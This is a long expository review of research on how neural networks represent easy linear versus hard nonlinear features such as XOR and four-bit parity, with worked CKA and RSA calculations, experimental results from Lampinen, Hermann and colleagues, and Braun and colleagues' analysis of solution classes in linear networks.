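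## The view that nonlinear features can be represented in more ways than linear ones

Andrew Lampinen, Katherine Hermann and their co-authors argue that this freedom in the earlier layers depends on the kind of feature a network computes. They say a network has essentially one sensible way to represent a linear feature, such as the value of one bit. It can represent a nonlinear feature, such as XOR, in several ways, and no linear map turns one of these into another. Separately trained networks could therefore have very similar representations of simple features but much less similar representations of hard ones, even if they all answer every question correctly.

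The argument goes back to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), in which Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by RSA. In their supplementary material, they use an example with two hidden units to explain why similarity might be lower on nonlinear tasks than on simpler ones. The example below is a close variant.

### Two networks that compute XOR

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Networks A and B each take two bits, X and Y, and have one hidden layer of two ReLUs.

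| Input XY | XOR | A: ReLU(1−X−Y) | A: ReLU(X+Y−1) | B: ReLU(X−Y) | B: ReLU(Y−X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network A has one unit for "neither bit is on" and one for "both are on". Subtracting both outputs from 1 gives XOR. Network B has one unit for "only X" and one for "only Y", and adding their outputs gives XOR. Both readouts are weighted sums with at most a constant added. One hidden unit is not enough, because a ReLU unit's output never decreases as its weighted sum grows. A threshold on the output is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR.

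A's hidden layer gives 01 and 10 the same pattern, (0, 0), while B's gives them different patterns. A map from A's layer to B's would have to send one point to two places, which no function can do, however complicated. The reverse map fails as well, because B gives 00 and 11 the same pattern and A separates them. *Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, describes the two solutions as discarding different pieces of information. A and B therefore fail even the loosest of the standards for a shared representation, an invertible map of any kind. If the four inputs are equally likely, each layer keeps 1.5 of the input's 2 bits of information, and the two layers share exactly one bit, XOR.

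### What the similarity scores make of them

Each layer has two perpendicular directions, one for XOR and one for a by-product of how the network computes XOR. A's units add up to 1 − XOR, and the second minus the first is X + Y − 1, which is the number of ones minus 1. B's units add up to XOR, and the first minus the second is X − Y, which shows which bit is larger.

After centering, the squared activity summed over the four inputs is 1/2 along the XOR direction and 1 along the by-product. XOR therefore explains one third of the variance in each network and the by-product explains two thirds, although both networks compute XOR without error.

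These amounts are all that linear CKA needs. The XOR directions of A and B overlap perfectly, while the two by-products are uncorrelated with each other and with XOR. In the expansion by principal directions only one term survives:

CKA(A, B) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1² + (1/2)²) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

The sum of squares is the same for both networks, so the two square roots in the denominator multiply to 1.25. CCA, which ignores variance, gives one correlation of 1 and one of 0, for a mean of 0.5.

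RSA gives a more extreme result, a correlation of −0.8 between the two networks' distance tables. In A, the distance between 01 and 10 is zero, and the distance between 00 and 11 is √2. In B, these distances are swapped. The remaining four distances are all 1 in both networks. Hermann and Lampinen report the same correlation for their version. Their first network has an OR unit where A has a "neither bit is on" unit, but OR is one minus that unit, so the distances are the same.

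Layers that represent only a single bit cannot differ in these ways. Suppose a network computes X using one hidden unit that depends only on X. The unit has just two levels of activity, so its activity is a rescaled and shifted copy of X. CKA does not change when activity is rescaled, flipped in sign or shifted by a constant, so it is 1 between any two such layers, and X explains all the variance in each.

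### Ways to compute four-bit parity

XOR is the smallest case of parity, and the number of ways to compute parity grows quickly with the number of bits. Lampinen and colleagues use the parity of four bits, W, X, Y and Z, as the standard hard feature in their experiments.

One method of computing the parity of four bits W, X, Y and Z is to count the ones. Let S = W + X + Y + Z, and take four hidden units with activities S, ReLU(S−1), ReLU(S−2) and ReLU(S−3). Adding them with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as S runs from 0 to 4, which is the parity. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, a linear regression on S accounts for 91% of the variance in this layer, while parity accounts for about 1%. Parity can therefore be read perfectly from a layer whose variance mostly reflects the number of ones, which is a weighted sum of the inputs.

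Another method takes the XOR of two pairs of bits and then the XOR of the two results. There are three ways to pair the bits: W with X and Y with Z, W with Y and X with Z, or W with Z and X with Y. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a training algorithm that compiles circuits of AND, OR and XOR gates into ReLU networks that compute them exactly, so a network with enough layers can implement any of these groupings. Starting with a pair and adding the other bits one at a time gives 12 more, so there are 15 ways to build four-bit parity out of two-input XORs. For eight bits, there are 135,135.

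Suppose a layer holds just the two results of the first step. The first pairing gives W⊕X and Y⊕Z, where ⊕ stands for XOR, and the second gives W⊕Y and X⊕Z. Each result in one network is uncorrelated with each result in the other, so CKA is exactly zero, although both networks need only one more XOR to reach the same answer. Counting gives 0011 and 0101 the same representation, while the first pairing separates them. It also separates 0000 from 0011, which the first pairing merges.

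The last step also produces by-products. A network can combine its two results by A's method or by B's, so the three pairings give six possible final hidden layers. Parity explains one third of the variance in each layer, and the by-products of different layers are uncorrelated. CKA between any two of the six is therefore 0.2 again.

### What extra width does

Real layers have many more units than these tasks require. The penultimate layer in Lampinen and colleagues' basic experiments has 64, which is enough to hold several solutions at once. They argue that this spreads the variance from computing a nonlinear feature over more dimensions that vary in dissimilar ways, so separate networks look less alike and the feature directly accounts for less of the variance.

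The XOR example supports part of this. If one layer of four contains the units of both A and B, all at the same scale, the variance splits equally between XOR, X + Y and X − Y. Each by-product's share of the variance drops from two thirds to one third, so each solution is harder to see.

XOR's share has not changed, however, because XOR appears in both solutions and its variance adds up along with the rest. The share that a feature explains in a combined layer is the average of its shares in the parts, weighted by their variance, so mixing solutions cannot push it below the lowest of those shares. The low share comes from the by-products already present in the two-unit networks.

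Mixing can also make networks more alike. Two runs that both contain an even mixture of A and B have a CKA of 1. If A's units supply 80% of the variance in one run and 20% in the other, CKA is 0.61, compared with 0.2 when one run contains only A and the other only B. Hermann and Lampinen's two-unit example yields a similarity of −0.8, and in 2020 they suggested that mixing is why networks computing XOR have positive similarity instead. They still expected a wide network to favour one solution, which would leave similarity lower than on simpler tasks, but this follows only if separate runs favour different solutions.

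Theoretical work on XOR gives some reason to expect even mixtures instead. In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) studied wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on small batches of examples (SGD). Two of the input bits determined the answer and the rest were noise. Her proof divides training into two phases. First, many units grow largely independently of one another until each of the four combinations of the two relevant bits has a large group of units that respond to it. Then the groups grow and rebalance until the network does well on all four. A narrow network might miss a group because of unlucky starting weights. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) derives a lower bound on the chance of finding all four directions in XOR-like data. In the limit of tight clusters, the bound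 is about 79% with ten units and 99% with twenty.

Glasgow's networks produce this outcome partly because their units have no constant terms. B's units can raise the output for 01 and 10, but nothing lowers it for 00 and 11. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses the same design with inputs of −1 and 1, and gives the smallest optimal classifier for XOR. When the inputs are converted back to 0 and 1, that classifier's four units are A's two and B's two, each multiplied by 2. So the theory shows that training can find and keep both solutions when the network needs both. It doesn't show what happens in networks with constant terms, where either solution is enough. Balanced performance on the four combinations also doesn't guarantee equal variance.

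There may also be a limit to how many solutions extra width can add. According to *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026), SGD under certain assumptions aligns each hidden unit's input weights and bias with one of a limited number of directions. The limit depends on the training inputs, and any units beyond it are scaled copies of others.

### How much depends on "natural" representations

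Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim about linear features to the *natural* ways of representing them. For example, a footnote in *Representation biases* suggests counting the ways available to the smallest two-layer network that computes the feature. That network has one hidden unit for a single bit and two for XOR.

Without the restriction to the fewest units needed, a linear feature can vary just as much as XOR does. A network can also compute X by adding ReLU(X−Y) and ReLU(X+Y−1). The first unit is on when X is on without Y, the second when X is on with Y, and their sum is always X. The layer now carries information about Y that the task doesn't need, and X explains only one third of the variance. Another network could split X by a third bit, Z, in the same way. CKA between these two networks is 0.2, the same as for A and B. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and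 Saxe, 2025) shows that even networks that are linear throughout can compute the same function with different representations.

The argument must therefore also assume that training tends towards economical solutions, at least ones that don't split a bit according to irrelevant bits. This is plausible, because splitting X by Y doesn't help the network, whereas every two-unit solution to XOR must include some by-product. But it is a claim about training, and the algebra of XOR cannot establish it because it only shows which representations are possible.

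"Linear" also has to be read narrowly here. The AND of two bits is a linear feature if that means a weighted sum and a threshold can compute it. One unit can represent it, but that unit could be ReLU(X+Y−1), which is active only for 11, or ReLU(X+Y), with the threshold between 1 and 2. The first has two levels of activity and the second has three, so no linear map turns the first into the second, and their CKA is 0.67. The claim of a single natural representation is safe for a feature that copies one input bit. This reading fits the practice of Lampinen and colleagues, whose set of hard features starts with the AND of groups of inputs.

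For XOR, by contrast, the smallest networks can differ more than A and B suggest. Network C, with units ReLU(2X−Y) and ReLU(1+Y−2X), also solves the task, since the units sum to 1 + XOR. Its by-product is 3X − Y − 1, and XOR explains only 9% of its variance. C has a CKA of 0.22 with A and 0.76 with B. The units ReLU((1+c)X − Y) and ReLU(c + Y − (1+c)X) give another solution for every positive number c. C represents each of the four inputs differently, so a nonlinear map can turn it into A or B, but a linear one can't. The contrast that Lampinen and colleagues draw therefore holds up well within the smallest networks, where a copied bit has one representation up to scale and shift, while XOR has a continuum of representations that no linear map connects.

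The contrast is weaker in deeper networks, because a further layer could contain one unit that adds B's two units together, or one that subtracts A's two units from 1. Either unit would hold only XOR, so the two would match perfectly, as two copies of a bit do. The by-products arise in the layer that combines the bits, and later layers can discard them. Lampinen and colleagues mostly measure the penultimate layer of networks with four hidden layers, where a finished parity bit would be enough. They point out that, with two yes-or-no outputs, all but two dimensions of that layer are irrelevant to behaviour. The argument can explain differences in that layer only if training leaves by-products there that the output does not use.

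Lampinen and colleagues devised a check for such leftovers. They give every possible combination of the relevant bits its own label, which makes 16 labels for four-bit parity, and predict the layer's activity from the labels instead of from the parity. Any function of those bits, including a nonlinear one, is a weighted sum of the labels, so the regression captures the by-products of every method. In A and B, the four labels explain all of the variance, while XOR explains a third. The check does not detect units that mix in irrelevant inputs, like those that split X by Y, and it requires knowing in advance which inputs matter. In a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature, the check can show whether a small share of variance arises because the network represents the hard feature weakly or because it represents the pieces of the computation strongly.

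## Experiments with networks that compute an easy and a hard feature

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks from separate runs resembled each other less when they had learned a hard feature than when they had learned an easy one, and offered the two-unit XOR example as a possible explanation. Their 2020 study and a larger one that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann published in 2024 supply most of the experimental evidence for the view that nonlinear features vary more. The experiments measured strength, which is the share of variance that a feature explains within a single network, and variability, which is how much the representation differs between runs that learned the same task. Networks could represent a feature weakly but in the same way in every run, so showing that a feature is weak does not show that it varies.

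### Similarity between runs in the 2020 study

Hermann and Lampinen gave their networks 32 input bits, 16 carrying an easy, linear feature and 16 carrying a hard one, XOR. Each network had to match a label with its single output. XOR agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement ranged from 50%, or chance, to 100%. A network could rely on the easy feature alone when it agreed 100% of the time, but had to learn XOR to do well when it agreed only 50% of the time.

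They trained five networks in each condition and compared the last hidden layers by RSA, measuring the distance between two activity patterns as one minus their correlation. Two networks trained with a perfect easy feature were much more alike than two trained with a useless one. Euclidean distances and CKA gave similar results.

But the two conditions differed in more than linearity. The easy feature could account for every label, while XOR gave the wrong label for one example in ten, and a network could fit those examples only by memorizing them. The training set also had only 256 examples. In a similar condition, where the easy feature agreed with the label 65% of the time, the networks still used XOR less than 80% of the time at the end of training. Some of the variability may therefore come from memorized noise or incomplete learning rather than from the number of ways to compute XOR.

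Hermann and Lampinen avoided the noisy labels by training two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify synthetic images by shape, texture or colour. Texture was the hardest to read out of an untrained network. Across five runs per condition, the mean correlation was 0.408 between two networks trained on texture and 0.624 between two trained on shape. Two untrained networks scored 0.619, so learning texture left the networks less alike than before training. The comparison shows that networks trained on a harder feature can end up less alike, but it doesn't isolate the difference between linear and nonlinear features, because the shapes appeared at random positions and angles, which makes shape a nonlinear function of the pixels too.

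Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on the binary inputs to report both features. These networks closely resembled the ones that had learned only the easy feature, even though they could report the hard one too. A similarity score can therefore depend mostly on one feature and barely reflect another that the network also represents.

When the two features shared a single output, the networks relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on an XOR that was right 90% of the time. Comparing the representations of two features that a network had learned equally well therefore required a different design.

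### An easy bit and a hard parity in the same network

In the 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues trained the network to compute bit A at one output and the parity of W, X, Y and Z at another. The two features were statistically independent. The main text describes 32 input bits, but the appendix describes 64, with the easy bit copied onto four of them so that both features involved the same number of inputs. With a single easy bit, the gap was slightly smaller but the overall pattern was the same.

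The network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Lampinen and his co-authors trained it on 4,096 examples, ten times from different random starts, and it reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both features. They measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer each feature explained, using the regression defined earlier, which predicts the centered activity φ(I) from the feature's value.

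For a feature that is true for half the inputs, the resulting R² has a simple geometric meaning. The best prediction for any input is the average activity of all inputs with the same feature value. If m₁ is the average when the feature is true and m₀ the average when it is false, then

R² = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (4 × average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

so the variance explained depends on how far apart the two groups of inputs lie.

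*Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. This tenfold difference in variance means that the two groups for bit A lie about three times as far apart as the two groups for parity. Because the features are independent, their shares of the variance don't overlap, and a little under half of the variance is explained by neither.

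Learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant, so the gap did not come only from the easy feature's head start. A linear readout could recover bit A from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained networks learned it almost at once. But its variance kept growing long afterwards, most noticeably while the networks were getting better at parity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at once, adding hard features likewise raised the variance of the easier ones, and adding easy features lowered the variance of the harder ones.

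Among the 64 units in one network's penultimate layer, those that ended up with the most variance from parity had also started with the most variance from bit A. Most of these units still responded more strongly to A. Harder features also involved fewer units.

Deeper networks had larger gaps, but the width of the layers had little effect. If wide layers dilute a nonlinear feature by holding several solutions at once, the gap would be expected to grow with width, so this result is some evidence against that explanation. However, the range of widths was modest, and even the narrowest layers may have been wide enough to hold several solutions.

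### How much learning order and multiple solutions explain

Lampinen and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. One was that networks favour whatever they learn first, which is normally the easy feature. To reverse the order, they trained a network on parity alone until it had learned it, and only then added the easy feature. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Parity explained more variance at first, but fell behind soon after the network began to learn the easy feature. Training on the easy feature first changed little, as expected if networks learn it first anyway.

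The other explanation was that a network might represent the pieces of the parity computation strongly and the finished answer weakly. The check described earlier, which predicts the activity from labels for the 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z, tests this. If m_p is the average centered activity for combination p, the share of variance that the labels explain is

R²(patterns) = (average over p of ‖m_p‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

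This share divides into 15 independent parts, one for each of the four single bits, the six XORs of two bits, the four parities of three bits and the parity of all four. The original regression counts only the last part, and the new one counts all 15.

The table shows how far each test closed the gap.

| Training | Hard feature measured by its value | Hard feature measured by all patterns of its inputs |
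|---|---|---|
| Both features at once | Easy feature far ahead | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Gap narrower, easy feature still ahead | No gap, and in some cases a slight lead for the hard feature |

In the 2024 study, each explanation accounts for part of the gap, and the two together account for all of it. *Representation biases* attributes only "most" of the gap to the combination. The effects do not simply add up. The learning curves suggest that this is because, when the network learns parity first, the variance from the input patterns grows much more than the variance from parity itself. Much of the hard feature's gain from being learned first therefore appears only in the regression on patterns. Training on parity first also gives the network more total practice on it, so the experiment changes more than the order.

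The appendix reports that even before training, the patterns of W, X, Y and Z explained more variance than the easy feature did. An untrained network hasn't learned any steps towards computing parity, so its activity only reflects its inputs. Some of the pattern variance in a trained network could be left over from before training, though perhaps amplified. The test measures how much activity depends on the hard feature's inputs, but it doesn't show that the network uses all of this activity to compute parity. It also examines each network separately, so it doesn't show that different runs compute parity in different ways.

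The test also requires knowing in advance which inputs matter. Four relevant bits give only 16 labels, so a modest set of inputs contains many examples of each. An experimenter who did not know which four bits mattered would have to label all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations of 32 bits. Almost every new input would then have a label that was missing from the data used to fit the regression, so the regression could predict nothing about it. Testing every group of four bits would be feasible here, but only for someone who already knew that the feature involved four bits. Nobody has a list of the relevant inputs for a language model or a brain, and Lampinen and his co-authors acknowledge that this makes the correction impractical outside small controlled tasks.

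### Whether the network uses the weaker signal

A regression can pick up activity that has no effect on the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore changed the activity directly in one of their trained networks. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activity the regression predicted when the feature was true and when it was false. They then added a positive or negative multiple of this difference to the activity for each test input.

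Changing the activity along the easy feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about bit A for every input without changing any answer about parity. Changing it along the hard feature's direction reversed the parity answers, and did not affect the bit A answers unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the parity answers took smaller changes than reversing the bit A answers, as expected if the two parity groups lie closer together. The 5% of variance is therefore enough to control the output. The experiment cannot rule out contributions from other signals, because a strong artificial change can override them.

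The difference in strength also affects common methods of analysis. Researchers often simplify a network by keeping only the few principal directions with the most variance. In one network, two directions were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on parity stayed at chance until Lampinen and his co-authors kept at least four. In plots of the principal directions, parity first appeared along the third, and each additional easy feature pushed it one place further down. Someone who looked only at the first two directions would conclude that the network computed little besides bit A.

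How strongly a network represents a feature also influences whether new classifiers rely on it. Lampinen and his co-authors trained classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. The weak representation of parity, the hard feature, was enough for the network's original output, but it put parity at a disadvantage when the new classifiers were trained.

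### Similarity between runs in the later studies

To measure variability, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features of varying difficulty, with five runs for each pair. They compared the runs by RSA, using Euclidean distances between activity patterns and Pearson correlation between the resulting tables of distances. Two networks that each computed two parities scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only linear features. Results were similar with cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the activity patterns, and with rank correlation in place of Pearson correlation.

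*Representation biases* presents the same comparison for networks trained on several easy tasks or several hard ones, again with five networks per combination. Networks trained on hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on strictly easier tasks on the same input bits. Lampinen and colleagues also confirm the 2020 result that a network computing both an easy and a hard feature looks very similar to one computing only the easy feature and very different from one computing only the hard feature. Even networks trained on the hard feature alone did not look particularly similar to one another.

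Two networks that compute the same function can have lower similarity scores with each other than with a layer that does not compute it. The small XOR networks A and B have a CKA of only 0.2 with each other, but each has a CKA of 0.63 with a layer that only copies the two input bits onto two units. RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same order, with −0.8 for A with B and −0.32 for either network with the copying layer. Each XOR network carries a different combination of the two bits as a by-product, and the copying layer contains both combinations. Trained networks could show the same pattern if separate runs reached different solutions.

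Noise could also produce this pattern, even if the networks all compute parity the same way. Suppose the distance table of every hard-task network correlates at 0.6 with a common structure, and the rest of each table is unrelated noise, perhaps from input bits the task does not need. Two such tables would correlate at only 0.36, because both are noisy. The table of a network that represented the common structure without noise would correlate with each of them at 0.6.

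The similarity scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations. One test would be to average each network's activity over all inputs with the same values of W, X, Y and Z, which would remove most of the noise, and then compare the 16 averages between runs. If the averages differed in ways that no linear map could undo, the runs would have represented the four bits differently. Neither the 2024 study nor *Representation biases* reports such a comparison. The experiments support the claim that hard-task networks look more variable under RSA, but they provide only indirect evidence that this variability comes from different solutions to the nonlinear feature.

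Researchers who test a model of the brain often use the agreement between two people's brains as a ceiling on the model's score, assuming that any remaining difference is noise. But in the experiment, networks trained on easy tasks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that a model could reach the ceiling while missing computations that all the brains perform, if different brains represent those computations in incompatible ways.

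### Results in transformers, and the exceptions

The experiments with transformers and image classifiers measured only strength. The transformers in Lampinen and colleagues' study had an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which outputs the answers one at a time. In the simplest task, the input was a string of letters. Some features were true if a few letters all matched a target, others if all but one matched, and the hardest if an odd number matched. Across 128 runs, the simpler features explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, as in the earlier networks. In the encoder, no feature explained much variance, though the more complex ones still tended to explain less.

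Unlike bit A and parity, the features in this comparison did not have to share one pattern of activity. The decoder outputs their values at different positions, and the study measured each feature at its own position. Position itself also mattered, because features that came earlier in the transformer's output tended to explain more variance.

Two more elaborate tasks showed that other properties of a feature can outweigh its complexity. The first used strings of nested brackets. In the decoder's last layer, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance. In the encoder, nesting depth explained the most, although working it out requires the structure of the whole string. The second task used English sentences from a simple grammar. Near the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, even though the transformer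 could have worked out the noun's number from its identity. This is probably because there were many possible nouns but only two possible numbers, so the decoder had to distinguish more possible answers for the noun.

The variance a feature explained also depended on how common it was in the training data. In the simple networks, a feature that was true for 10% of the inputs explained less than an equally difficult one that was true for half of them, though the networks computed both perfectly.

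The preference for easy features can also reverse. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Without dropout, the easy feature had a large lead under every optimizer (procedure for adjusting the weights) that Lampinen and his co-authors tried. With moderate dropout, the easy feature kept its lead under plain gradient descent, but the hard feature ended slightly ahead under Adam, a widely used optimizer. This reversal appeared only once training had run to completion; when the networks were 90% to 95% accurate on the hard feature, the easy one was still dominant. Transformers trained with dropout kept their usual order even at the end of training. Because large models rarely train to completion on their tasks, Lampinen and his co-authors expect them to favour easy features too, but they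 did not test any.

Image classifiers were a second exception. Networks learned to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, and colour was the easiest to learn. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance at the layer that pools information from across the image. In *ResNets*, which have extra connections that carry activity past some of the layers, shape explained the most, although the networks learned it last. When the images also contained two irrelevant objects and the answers were yes or no, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in ResNets. Lampinen and his co-authors suggest that the extra connections favour features that require information from a larger area, but this is at best part of the explanation, because the pattern reversed when there were more objects.

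In another image task, the networks had to compute relations between objects, such as whether two of them had the same colour. At the pooling layer, both designs represented the properties of single objects more strongly than these relations, but almost all the differences had disappeared by the penultimate layer. Networks therefore often represent simple features more strongly, but the size and sometimes the direction of the difference depend on the design, the training method, the task and the layer.

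### Evidence from larger networks and from 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated these experiments in a large model, with features of known difficulty and several independent runs. The nearest evidence is from *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024), which studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Lampinen and Hermann were among its co-authors, so it is not an independent check on their claims.

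Nobody knows in advance which features such a network computes. Fel and colleagues used an algorithm to extract 10,000 directions from its penultimate layer, about five for every unit, and treated each as a feature. They scored a feature's complexity as

K = 1 − (average over layers of the information about the feature that a linear readout can extract)

Features that a weighted sum can recover from the first layers onwards, such as the colour of grass or sky, have low scores, while those it can recover only near the end, such as a structured part of an object, have high scores.

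The network learned simple features earlier than complex ones, and the simple ones mattered more to its decisions. The features that mattered most also became readable at earlier layers as training went on. These findings fit the account of learning order and extend it to a network trained on natural photographs. Fel and his co-authors studied only one network, so the findings do not test variability. Importance for decisions also differs from variance explained. In the 2024 experiments, a feature that explained 5% of the variance fully controlled one of the outputs.

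*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies Lampinen and his co-authors' result about the strength of features to the question of why a language model may state a fact correctly in one language but not in another. Its hypothesis is that when a text's language is both easy to recognize and useful for prediction, the model learns this feature early and it dominates the representation. Texts in different languages would then be represented far apart, and facts would not transfer between languages. The paper does not compare an easy and a hard feature that a model has learned equally well.

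In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions sentence representations effectively occupy in six large language models. More complex constructions, such as one clause embedded in the middle of another, occupied more dimensions than simpler ones. This is compatible with the idea that complex computations spread activity more widely. But the study varied the complexity of the sentences, whereas Lampinen and his co-authors varied the complexity of the questions a network must answer about the same inputs.

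Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that models and brains may resemble each other mainly because both represent the easiest features strongly. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It breaks a language model's activity into features that range from general to specific, and finds that the most general ones contribute most to predicting activity in the brain's language areas. However, general features, which apply to many inputs, are not necessarily easy to compute.

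Smaller models provide direct evidence on variability between runs. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The inputs identified the cities by code numbers and did not include their coordinates. CKA varied substantially between three runs on the same task even though the networks reached high accuracy, so equally successful transformers can differ internally. Park did not, however, rank the tasks from linear to nonlinear.

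When Park trained the networks on two or three tasks at once, they became more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common. They also varied less from run to run. More demanding training thus went with less variability, the opposite of what one might expect from the parity experiments. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, showed a similar pattern in work from 2025. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), that work found that harder tasks made the networks' learned dynamics more alike across runs, even as their weights became more different.

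## The view that a network's function does not fix its representation

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to nonlinear features, which a network can compute in several ways. Braun and colleagues argue that representations can vary just as freely when the task is linear. They studied fully linear networks, where every solution can be derived exactly, and found that networks computing the same function can have almost any pattern of activity in the hidden layer. So if two networks share a representation, the task alone cannot explain it.

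### Four classes of solution to a linear task

The networks have two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. An input x produces the hidden activity h = W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. The training data constrain only the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, the pair QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same outputs for any invertible matrix Q.

Those solutions are all linearly equivalent, but others are not. Inputs usually vary in ways that don't matter to the task, and the first layer can either keep or discard this variation. Suppose a network has to output the first of two unrelated numbers. Its hidden layer could encode both, with a readout weight of zero on the second, or it could encode only the first. In the latter case, no map, linear or nonlinear, can recover the second number from the hidden layer.

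Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution, all of which reach the lowest possible training error (zero if some linear map fits the data exactly). In the table, ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries, and X now holds one training input per column.

| Class | What it minimizes besides the training error | Similarities between training inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
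| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the hidden activity and the readout weights | Fixed, and reflect the targets |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Fixed, and reflect both inputs and targets |

General and least-squares solutions differ only in how they treat kinds of input missing from the training data, so they allow the same hidden activity on that data. This activity must retain the information required for the task in a form the readout can separate from everything else, but is otherwise unconstrained. In the two minimum-norm classes, the data determine the hidden activity up to a rotation or reflection. Any two solutions from the same class therefore have identical tables of dot products and a CKA of 1.

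Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with 16 items, such as a pea, that belong to a hierarchy of categories. The network receives a random vector for each item and has to report which of 31 categories the item belongs to. In one general solution, the activity of the hidden units across the 16 items forms a picture of an elephant, and the network still answers correctly. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activity. The minimum-weight-norm solution also shows the hierarchy, but mixed with chance similarities between the random input vectors.

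They also moved pairs of networks at random through the solutions in a class and compared them by RSA along the way. For two least-squares solutions, the correlation varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. For two solutions of the same minimum-norm class, it stayed constant. A minimum-weight-norm solution and a minimum-representation-norm solution correlated imperfectly even when they computed the same function. Linear regression was no better a test of shared function, because how well one network predicted another depended mostly on the classes they came from.

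### How stretching one direction changes the score

A small example shows how far the score can move while the function stays the same. Take a network that has to output its two inputs unchanged, and let the inputs be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The simplest solution sets both weight matrices to the identity. Now multiply the first matrix by diag(10, 1), which makes the first hidden unit ten times as active, and the second by the inverse, diag(0.1, 1). The output is the same for every input. The hidden variances were 1 and 1 and are now 100 and 1, so

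CKA = (1 × 100 + 1 × 1) / ( √(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²) ) ≈ 0.71

CCA still gives a perfect score because the two layers are linearly equivalent. If another network stretches the second unit instead of the first, its CKA with the earlier stretched network is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, even though both networks copy their inputs.

The stretch raises the sum of the squared weights from 4 to 100 + 1 + 0.01 + 1, or about 102. A direction stretched by a factor s contributes s² + 1/s², which is smallest when s is 1. A penalty on squared weights therefore rules out every stretch and leaves only rotations and reflections, which don't affect CKA.

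In higher dimensions, the same drop in CKA requires a smaller relative increase in the sum of squared weights. If the network copies 100 numbers instead of two and stretches one of them tenfold, its CKA with the unstretched network is about 0.20, while the sum of squared weights rises only from 200 to 298. So a network can be fairly close to the minimum sum and still have a low CKA with a network that reaches it.

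### Which pressures select a shared representation

Braun and colleagues asked which advantages, apart from low training error, would favour solutions with a fixed table of similarities. Good performance on new data does not favour them, because the error on any input depends only on the product W₂W₁. Networks with the same product therefore generalize equally well, even if their hidden layers differ.

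Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't fix the hidden representation either. Random noise of variance σ² on each input number passes through both layers and increases the average squared error by σ²‖W₂W₁‖². Minimizing this increase selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden representations are almost unconstrained.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, adds an error that depends on the representation. Noise in W₂ adds more error when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and noise in W₁ adds more when the readout weights that pass it on are large. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is a constant plus a term proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², so only minimum-representation-norm solutions are optimal. In the example with two inputs, small random noise of equal variance in all the weights adds about 25 times as much error to the stretched network's output as to the original's.

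Braun and colleagues suggest that this may explain why brains and artificial networks often have similar representations, since both may be under pressure to tolerate imprecise connections. They call this an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of particular systems, rather than a general principle. Their analysis describes the available solutions without assuming a learning procedure, so it does not show which ones training reaches.

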